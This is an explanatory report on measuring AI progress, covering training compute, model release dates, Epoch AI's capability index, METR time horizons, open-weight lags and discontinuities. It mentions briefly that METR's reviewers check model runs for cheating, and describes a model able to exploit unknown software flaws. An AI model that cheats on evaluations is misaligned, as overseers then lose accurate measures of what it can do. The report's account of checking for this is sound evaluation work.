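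Growth in training compute has three main sources. In an analysis of frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI found that each year developers used about 1.7 times as many chips, used chips that were about 1.4 times as fast, and trained for about 1.5 times as long. Training time can't keep growing for long. Epoch AI calculates that a run of more than about nine months is a poor investment, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods and still finish sooner. At the recent growth rate of 1.4× a year, frontier runs would reach that limit around 2027. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would slow from 5× a year to about 3.6×.

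### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used roughly 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT than for the one before, until GPT-5 broke the pattern in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and, more recently, to reason through problems step by step. Most developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason, which appeared around September 2024, made post-training far more valuable. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer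 using these methods could cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training performs as well as an earlier one with $200 million and $2 million.

That explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI says this would have needed more experiments and more high-quality training data, and that competition left OpenAI too little time.

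"Training compute" covers only the final training run, so it leaves out the experiments that went into developing GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. It is also unclear how to count the compute behind a large model that developers use to write training data for a smaller one.

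A list of the largest models therefore differs from a list of the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. At 5× a year, the compute used by the largest models would have grown about 56-fold over the same period. The two lists would give very different estimates of how much compute the leading systems need.

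### What developers no longer publish

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not publish the model's size or training compute. Other leading developers have kept such figures private. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues had already listed undisclosed models as one possible cause of the slowdown among large systems.

Epoch AI's table of notable models with compute estimates tends to omit models whose developers disclose little. Thompson's and Globaïa's timelines share seven models from January to September 2025. The table covers the same months but lacks three of them: Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and GPT-5. It includes many models whose developers publish more, nine of them from Chinese companies. A line fitted to the table's 2025 points would therefore over-represent developers who disclose their methods, and those developers mostly train smaller models.

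Published parameter counts alone can give a misleading picture of growth. Some developers put the number of parameters, in billions, in a model's name. The largest such number in the table is 540, for Google's PaLM in April 2022. No later name has a larger one, including Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024 and Qwen3-Coder-480B in July 2025. A chart of these numbers would suggest that models stopped growing in 2022. But over roughly the same period, the highest compute estimate in the table rose 200-fold, from PaLM to Grok 4.

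Secrecy only partly explains why published parameter counts stayed flat. Developers had also begun to put more of their compute into data and less into size. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about 20 times as much text as Google had used for PaLM, judging by the table's compute estimates and the sizes of the two models. The flat line reflects both this shift and the missing models, and parameter counts alone don't show how much each contributed.

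For training compute, Epoch AI fills some of the gaps with its own estimates. It had better evidence about the chips used to train GPT-4.5 than about the number of operations, so it based a cost estimate on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. The high figures give nearly five times as many chip-days as the low ones. Epoch AI labels a compute estimate "likely" if it should be right within a factor of ten and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. It bases some of the speculative estimates on leaks or benchmark scores. A study of whether more compute leads to higher scores would be circular if it used estimates based on scores.

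Errors of this size matter most at the end of a fitted line. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the estimates imply growth of 4.2× a year. If the figure for Grok 4 were wrong by a factor of ten, the true rate could be as low as 2.7× or as high as 6.6×. A line fitted to dozens of models is less sensitive, unless the estimates for recent models are all wrong in the same direction.

In mid-2026 the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth of 5× a year would have led to a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. A chart of known runs would look the same whether nobody had trained a model that large or a developer had trained one without disclosing its compute.

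## Which version and which date a release record should use

Nearly every model exists for weeks or months before anyone outside its developer can use it, so even a well-documented model has several dates. OpenAI had GPT-4 in 2022 and began selling it in 2023. The 2022 date suits a history of research, and the 2023 date suits a history of products. As with backpropagation and AlexNet, a list that mixes the two kinds of date gives a false idea of how fast AI progressed.

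### Seven dates a model can have

| Date | Where to find it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | Technical report or system card, if the developer discloses it | GPT-4, August 2022 |
| First internal use | System card, occasionally | Early version of Claude Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026 |
| Announcement | Developer's post or launch event | OpenAI's o3, 20 December 2024 |
| Paper | Date it appeared online | GPT-3, 28 May 2020 |
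| Restricted preview | Launch post or system card | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 |
| General release | Product post or release notes | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 |
| Open weights | Upload to a public download site | Amazon Ergo, 1 December 2026 |

A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that many developers publish with a new model. A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters. Outsiders can check the last two dates, but they have to trust the developer on the first two, which most developers don't disclose.

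### How long developers have held models back

GPT-2 is the oldest well-known case among language models. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but published only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5 November. Thompson's *Timeline of AI and language models* lists "GPT-2 1.5B" under February, when nobody outside OpenAI could download that version.

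Thompson also counts 8 months between OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2, and 15 between GPT-2 and GPT-3. Moving GPT-2 to November 2019 changes these gaps to 17 and 6 months, which turns an apparent slowdown into a sharp acceleration. But the 6-month gap runs from the full release of GPT-2 to the GPT-3 paper of May 2020, which Thompson uses to date GPT-3. If both models are dated by when anyone could get the full version, the gap is 24 months, because OpenAI didn't drop the waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021.

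Anthropic's recent models have unusually full records. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff first spent 24 hours checking that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Anthropic then opened an early version to employees on 24 February 2026. The model proved able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without help, so on 7 April Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that maintain important software.

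The public got a model of the same class as Claude Mythos Preview on 9 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as one new model in two configurations. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, and Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, went on general release. Thompson's timeline has a row for Mythos Preview in April but none for either June release, so it doesn't show when the public could use a model of this kind.

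Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a much shorter restricted period. Google announced it on 28 October 2026 and gave it first to a select group of cybersecurity defenders (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). By the next day, it was top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking (Park, 2026, *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon Tops Benchmarks, But You Can't Use It*). Google released it more widely on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), but consumers still needed a subscription that starts at $100 a month in the United States.

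| Model | From | To | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | Announcement | Open weights | 8.7 |
| GPT-4 | End of training | Release to subscribers, 14 March 2023 | about 7 |
| o3 | Announcement | Release, 16 April 2025 | 3.8 |
| Mythos Preview | First internal use | Restricted preview | 1.4 |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | Restricted preview | General release | 2.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Restricted preview | Wider release | 0.4 |

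The last column isn't evidence that the delays are shrinking, because the rows start and end at different stages. GPT-4's seven months start at the end of training, and Google hasn't said when it finished training Carbon.

### How far ahead are the models inside?

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (August 2025) argued that developers increasingly had systems considerably more capable than anything the public could use. Its main example was an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and that OpenAI would not release for months. Mythos Preview fits the argument well. From late February to early June 2026, Anthropic's staff had a model that Anthropic describes as a striking leap over the best one available to the public when Mythos Preview was announced.

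These cases show that internal leads of several months exist, but not that the leads are growing. Measuring a trend would require the same two dates for each model in a series, which developers haven't published. The closest available data is in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, where miclchen, with the help of an AI model, compiled a list of how long outside testers had each model before release. The list covers only models whose testing time became public, and miclchen warns that these may not be typical.

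Access has changed more clearly. Epoch AI records the same publication and release date for each of the main GPT models from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Mythos Preview, in April 2026, and Carbon, in October, went to selected organisations first. *Claude Mythos*, by the blogger thezvi, calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially withheld from the public altogether. The comparison holds only for the full-sized GPT-2, since the smallest version was public from the first day. Google has made early access routine through its Fairwind Program, which Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* says gives trusted customers, government agencies and security partners its advanced models.

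A delay also matters more when models improve quickly. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the score rose by 8.2 points in 8.5 months, or about one point a month. At that pace, scores would rise by three or four points in the three and a half months between Mythos Preview's first internal use and Fable 5's release. Faster progress could therefore widen the gap in ability between internal and public models even if developers released everything as promptly as before.

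### One name, several versions

Choosing a date is harder when a model's name covers more than one system. Developers often offer a model as a series of dated snapshots, each a fixed copy of its parameters. Epoch AI's table lists two GPT-4 snapshots from 2023, with ECI scores of 126.0 for March and 121.8 for June. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the model may not have got worse, but a record that gives only "GPT-4" and a score doesn't show which snapshot was tested.

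The date in a snapshot's identifier can differ from the release date. The identifier for Claude Opus 4.5 ends in 20251101, but Anthropic released the model on 24 November 2025.

A developer can switch users to a newer snapshot without any action on their part by pointing the model's plain name at it. It can also change the software around the model without changing the parameters. Fable 5, for example, has classifiers, smaller programs that watch for risky topics such as hacking and hand those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. By 11 June, two days after the release, Anthropic had changed how the safeguard against helping rival AI developers worked. Anthropic listed the change in the system card's changelog but kept the model's name the same.

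Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two names for one set of parameters. A database of trained models could reasonably list them once, but a record of what people can use needs to list both, because Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes beside a chart of scores that Fable 5's result includes fallbacks to another model, so part of the score may belong to that model.

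"Preview" has no fixed meaning. Anthropic used it for a model available only to chosen partners, while Google used it for Gemini 3 Pro, which developers could use from the day it came out. A previewed model can also differ from the one later released. OpenAI showed test results for o3 in December 2024 but changed the model before releasing it in April 2025, so the December results are for a version that was never released. Epoch AI's entry for GPT-5.5 at its highest setting is based on a pre-release version but uses the public release date.

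Many recent models let the user choose how long they reason before answering, which further complicates a release record. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.2 at five levels, from none to extra high, but gives all five the same ECI score because it calculates one score per model. The highest level doesn't always score best. Anthropic first reported that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated business, at "max" effort, and later corrected this to "high".

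Version numbers can't replace scores. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, two months after GPT-4.5. On the ECI, GPT-4.1 scores 11.6 points above the original GPT-4, while GPT-5.1 scores 0.3 points below GPT-5, although both version numbers rose by 0.1. Developers choose these numbers partly to sell the model, and they don't have to keep the steps equal.

Adding or dropping a version can change the apparent pace of progress as much as changing a date. Thompson puts 14 months between GPT-4 and the model before it because he counts a 2022 update of GPT-3 as a release. Without that update, the gap is 34 months.

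### What Epoch AI's date column contains

Epoch AI's database of models has a single date field, "Publication date", which holds the date of publication, announcement or release. The definition doesn't specify which to use when they differ. If staff know only the month, they enter the 15th. If they know only the year, they enter 1 July, which can be wrong by up to six months.

The filled-in dates look like real ones. The database dates GPT-5-Codex to 15 September 2025, the day OpenAI released it. It dates Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to Sunday 15 June 2025, but Google's preview, the version Epoch AI tested, came out on Tuesday 17 June, so the 15th is probably a placeholder. An error of two days is harmless, but someone studying models from the 1980s could mistake a cluster of filled-in 1 July dates for a real cluster of breakthroughs.

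Mixing kinds of date does more damage to recent comparisons. The table behind Epoch AI's capability scores helps by adding a second column, the release date of the version it tested:

| Version tested | Publication date | Version release date | Difference in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 13 May 2024 | 20 November 2024 | 191 |
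| Gemini 2.5 Flash, September 2025 version | 17 April 2025 | 25 September 2025 | 161 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 February 2026 | 27 January 2026 | −6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |

The publication date for o3 is the date it was announced. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it is the date an earlier version was first released. A chart based on this column would show the September version of Gemini 2.5 Flash in use in April, more than five months too early.

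The choice of date can change how long a model appears to have led the field. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 has the longest lead on the ECI, at roughly a year, and OpenAI's o1 has the second longest, at a little over three months. The publication dates in the table give o1 a lead of only 15 days, from 5 December 2024 until o3 passed it. The version dates give it a lead of up to 120 days. Epoch AI's figure for o1 is therefore plausible with version dates, but with publication dates it is plausible only if the count starts from o1's preview in September.

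The version release date is the better choice for a score because it is the date of the system that produced the score. The announcement date is still useful as evidence of when a developer could first show that such a result was possible.

### Recomputing a lag

Many readers see these dates in claims that one group of developers is some number of months behind another. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts back from the day an open-weight model's parameters became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. By this measure, Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December 2026, because Fable 5 had reached Ergo's score on 9 June.

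Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If Mythos Preview would also have matched Ergo's score, the lag depends on which of Anthropic's dates is used:

| Anthropic date | Lag in days | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General release of Fable 5 | 175 | 5.7 |
| Restricted preview of Mythos Preview | 238 | 7.8 |
| First internal use of Mythos Preview | 280 | 9.2 |

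The lag grows by 60% without any change to Ergo. The last row is the least reliable, because the published test results come from the final version, while Anthropic's employees had an early version in February. It is also unfair to Amazon, because it compares one company's internal date with another's release date. If Amazon's staff had been using Ergo for six weeks before its release, comparing internal dates would bring the lag back to 238 days.

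The choice of date also matters for o3, an older case that requires no assumption about untested scores. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from China, scores 148.2 on the ECI, just above o3's 147.3. Kimi K2.5 came out 9.4 months after o3's release and 13.2 months after o3's announcement. The correct lag here is 9.4 months, because Epoch AI tested the version of o3 released in April.

Announcement dates can also distort the record for open-weight models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) dates Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 to 16 July 2026. Raschka calculates a 95-day lag for that model, counting to the day its weights became public. Mozilla's September ranking separately labels models that people can't yet download as "Weights promised, not shipped". Without such a label, a developer could appear to close the gap by announcing early.

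The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day each day until another open-weight model comes out. Epoch AI averages over every day, so its figure includes this waiting time, which Raschka's launch-day figures leave out.

Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also differ for reasons unrelated to dates. Epoch AI puts the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. It counts an open model as having caught up if the closed one isn't significantly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. If the open model has to score higher, the average lag rises to six months.

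The choice of tests can matter even more. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model matched American models released about two months earlier on the tests DeepSeek had chosen and reported, but on CAISI's own set of tests, some of them private, it matched GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so the longer lag deserves more weight, though it is still based only on publicly released models.

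For cybersecurity alone, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. The lag was four months on narrow tasks, where GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, and seven months on longer simulated attacks, where it matched one from November 2025. Barry found a similar lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

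A model's lead over a trend also depends on the date used. On its index of cybersecurity tests, Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend. If that figure uses the April date, plotting the model at its first internal use would make the lead about 8.4 months. Using the general release of Fable 5 in June would cut it to about five months, but that date would be wrong for cybersecurity. Fable 5's safeguards pass hacking requests to a weaker model, so its release didn't give the public Mythos-level hacking ability.

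### When the date has legal force

The European Union's AI Act attaches duties to the day a provider places a model on the EU market. The Act defines this as first supplying the model there for distribution or use in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. Finishing training or publishing a paper doesn't count. A restricted preview could count if a partner in the EU receives the model, because the definition doesn't require the model to be available to everyone.

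The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as documenting how a model works and what went into its training, began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 29 days later, on 7 August. If both models reached European customers on the day of release, xAI has the grace period for Grok 4, but OpenAI has none for GPT-5.

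Under the EU AI Act, providers have until 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a provider's further development of a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025. If it was built on the same pre-training run as Claude Opus 4, which came out in May, the 2027 deadline would apply to it too.

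## Capability scores plotted against release dates

A release date shows when people could use a model, but not what it could do. To include capability, researchers can plot each model's test score against its release date and fit a curve through the points. GPT-5, for example, was released on 7 August 2025 and scored 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and those two numbers determine its place on the chart. Researchers don't have to decide whether its release was a milestone, but they still have to use judgment in choosing the tests.

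Two measures, the ECI and the time horizon, get most of the attention. The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and is the length of task that a model completes about half the time.

### How the ECI combines tests

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years. A test hard enough for today's best models would have given GPT-4 a score near zero, and the best models now get nearly everything right on tests that suited GPT-4. Epoch AI links the tests through models that have taken several of them, using a method that psychologists developed for exams:

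expected score = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise with ability. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies the same method to individual mathematics questions.

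On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an *a* of 0.2, a model with an ability of 140 should score 12%, and models at 150, 160 and 170 should score 50%, 88% and 98%. Raising ability from 150 to 160 adds 38 percentage points to the expected score, but raising it from 160 to 170 adds only ten. This is why a benchmark stops being informative as scores approach 100%.

Epoch AI's capability scale has arbitrary units, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Twenty points is therefore the gap between two models released less than 14 months apart. The scale has no true zero, so a model at 160 isn't 7% better than one at 150.

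Scores also change when Epoch AI adds benchmarks and refits the scale. In an Epoch AI table that ends in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro is two points ahead of GPT-5.2. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, GPT-5.2 is ahead by a quarter of a point, although neither model had changed.

In the September data, Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 162.5, with a 90% range of 159.3 to 165.8. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

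### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's measure has a more intuitive unit, human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the steps:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31.
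2. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest it relies on estimates.
3. It runs each model six times on each task, and reviewers check for cheating.
4. It fits a curve for each model, *P* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*)), where *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the time horizon.

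A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project, such as freelancers, and someone who already knew the code would often be quicker.

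| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The figure for o3 comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The two Claude figures come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find its limit, and Opus 4.6 failed few of METR's tasks.

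In May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The problem affects growth rates too. From o3 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 3.6 months. With the ends of the interval for Opus 4.6, the answer could be anything from 1.9 to 6.3 months. (The o3 figure also predates the larger task set.)

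Errors in the human task times affect the growth rate less than the horizons themselves. An error that raised every horizon by the same percentage wouldn't change the slope. In March 2026, METR estimated that correcting for noisy task times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%, but that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make the long tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

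Equal steps on METR's chart aren't equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking a person two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Models that improve steadily would therefore move quickly from three minutes to 30 and then appear to slow down. This effect can't explain the fast growth after o3, which was already well past 30 minutes.

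### Four metrics and eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study tested whether AI progress had sped up on four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

Epoch AI's researchers knew that the choice of models could affect the answer, so they prepared each dataset in four ways:

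| Method | Data used |
|---|---|
| Record on release | Models that beat every earlier model |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Daily maximum | The best score available on each day |
| Daily interpolated | A straight line from each record to the next, read off daily |

They then fitted eight curves to each version of the data:

| Curve | What it implies about progress |
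|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant pace |
| Two straight lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Line with at most one bend | At most one change of pace, on a date the program picks |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Pace rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Pace rises at a rate set by the fitted exponent |
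| Exponential | Pace rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | Scores become infinite on a definite date |

OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

A flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers tested the curves on data they had held back. For the ECI, they fitted every curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each one missed the later scores. They then repeated this, adding one observation each time. They had decided in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the next six months. They also dropped single models, or blocks of 10% of the daily data, to see whether the ranking changed.

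Progress had sped up on the first three measures. The pair of straight lines gave the best predictions across them. It showed a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by growth two to three times as fast as for other models. The result held for all four ways of choosing data. But several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study can't show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. The difference matters a great deal for forecasts because the curves soon diverge.

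A single straight line predicted WeirdML scores best. Developers have put little of their recent training into writing code with five attempts and no tools, as WeirdML requires, which may be why progress on it didn't speed up. But the data covers only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could have gone unnoticed.

Holding back data protects against overfitting, but not against choosing curves with hindsight. The researchers included a split between reasoning and other models because they already knew that something had changed in 2024. They also acknowledge that the split isn't clean. In the same few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and more computing power for each answer.

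### Frequent releases and faster progress

A chart can show faster progress just because developers release models more often. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by one point a month. If the company releases a model once a year, its best public model is on average six months behind the internal one. If it switches to monthly releases, the average lag falls to half a month. During the switch, the best public score gains an extra 5.5 points on average, although research is no faster.

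Daily interpolation draws a straight line from each release to the next. This recovers the company's true line, because each model is on that line on the day it comes out. It also gives every day equal weight, whereas a count by release gives more weight to months with many releases. It can't correct for changes in how long developers hold back finished models.

The ECI records do come more often than they used to:

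| | March 2023 to June 2024 | September 2024 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records after the first | 4 | 12 |
| Average gap | 116 days | 53 days |
| Average gain per record | 1.0 points | 2.2 points |

If developers had only split the same progress into more releases, each gain would have been smaller. Instead the gains more than doubled, so the speed-up isn't just a matter of release dates. (The first average gap depends heavily on GPT-4, which led for 352 days. Claude 3 Opus ended that run by a third of a point, far less than the uncertainty in either score.)

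### April or September 2024?

Epoch AI has dated the change of pace in two ways. An earlier analysis put it in April 2024 and found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 afterwards. The September 2026 data is instead divided at the first reasoning models and shows gains of 6 points a year for other models and 14 for reasoning models.

The methods explain most of the difference. In the earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked for a bend in one series of records going back to December 2021. Later it sorted models by type, so the release of o1-mini fixed the date. The two analyses agree closely on the later rate but not on the earlier one:

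| Models used for the earlier rate | Earlier rate, points a year | Later rate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records, December 2021 to April 2024 | 8 | 15 | 1.9× |
| Non-reasoning records, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2× |
| All records, March 2023 to June 2024 | 2.3 | 14.2 | 6.2× |

The last row comes from a line fitted to just five models, starting with GPT-4. If GPT-4's true score were at the bottom of its 90% range, about 121, the slow period would mostly disappear. The first row relies on ECI scores from before 2023, which Epoch AI advises treating with caution. A rough doubling is the safest estimate.

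The April date also raises doubts about whether reasoning models caused the change, because it comes five months before the first one. Models without reasoning were improving faster too. Their best score rose by about 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then by about 11 a year up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Reasoning models probably account for much of the change, but not all of it.

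Estimates of how much growth in METR's time horizon has sped up vary as much. Epoch AI found a 40% speed-up from October 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025, which is about 50% faster. After METR enlarged its task set, the post *METR Time Horizons* calculated growth of about 10× a year, up from 3× before 2024, which is roughly twice as fast on a logarithmic scale.

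### Did progress at Anthropic double?

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of a possible second speed-up, this time inside Anthropic, which tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives METR's central figure as 1.9 times the earlier pace. For capabilities more broadly, Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025.

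METR concluded that AI's own contribution to research was probably the main reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, so outsiders can't check this conclusion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the earlier pace plausibly due to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

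Epoch AI's public scores provide a partial check. Here is how fast the best score rose, in ECI points a year:

| Period | Anthropic's models | All developers |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 to autumn 2025 | 13.5 | 12.8 |
| Autumn 2025 to 9 June 2026 | 22.4 | 18.2 |
| Autumn 2025 to 1 September 2026 | 16.9 | 13.5 |

If the count stops on the day Anthropic released Fable 5, Anthropic's progress sped up by a factor of 1.7, close to METR's 1.9. If it continues to September, the factor is about 1.2, because no model beat Fable 5 that summer. Across all developers, the speed-up nearly disappears. These figures aren't enough to refute METR's, which run to October and so cover a later period. A new record in the autumn would raise the figures in the last row again.

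The two indexes also contain different tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks their trends most likely differ because Anthropic's index has more coding and other multi-step work, while the top end of Epoch AI's depends mainly on mathematics. He gives more weight to Anthropic's because coding skill matters more for automating AI research.

### Do famous models stand out from the curve?

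Written timelines present particular models as sudden advances. AI Impacts devised a test for such claims. The test extends the earlier trend to the date of an event and calculates how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, the event added at once. A jump of at least ten years counts as a discontinuity.

AI Impacts applied this method to 37 technological trends, from ship sizes to explosives, and summarised the results in 2020. Ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress on some measure, including the first nuclear weapons, judged by explosive power per kilogram. Five more clearly produced between ten and a hundred years of progress. Another 48 exceeded ten years, but only against trends too unclear to trust. AlexNet, one of the few events on which written timelines agree, did not produce more than ten years of progress in reducing image recognition errors.

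Recent models are closer still to their trend. The last column below uses Epoch AI's line for reasoning models, which rises by about 1.2 points a month:

| Model | Released | ECI | Months ahead of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | −0.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.4 |

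All 13 reasoning models that set records are within two months of the line, partly because Epoch AI fitted the line to them. The uncertainty in Fable 5's score alone corresponds to nearly three months either way, so small jumps wouldn't show. R1 didn't set a record, yet it has four rows in Globaïa's timeline. It was news because a Chinese company had come close to the best American models and let anyone download the result.

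The first reasoning models are the best candidates for a jump. On its release, o1-mini was about eight months ahead of Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models, but that line includes models that came out later. AI Impacts' method, which extends only the earlier trend, puts o1-mini 3.2 years ahead. That trend is based on just five previous records, which are too few for a reliable estimate.

Ten years is also a very high threshold in such a fast-moving field. When horizons doubled every seven months, ten years of progress meant a factor of about 145,000. A jump of that size from two-hour tasks would have reached tasks that take one person about 145 working years. AI can therefore change quickly enough to surprise everyone without producing a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense.

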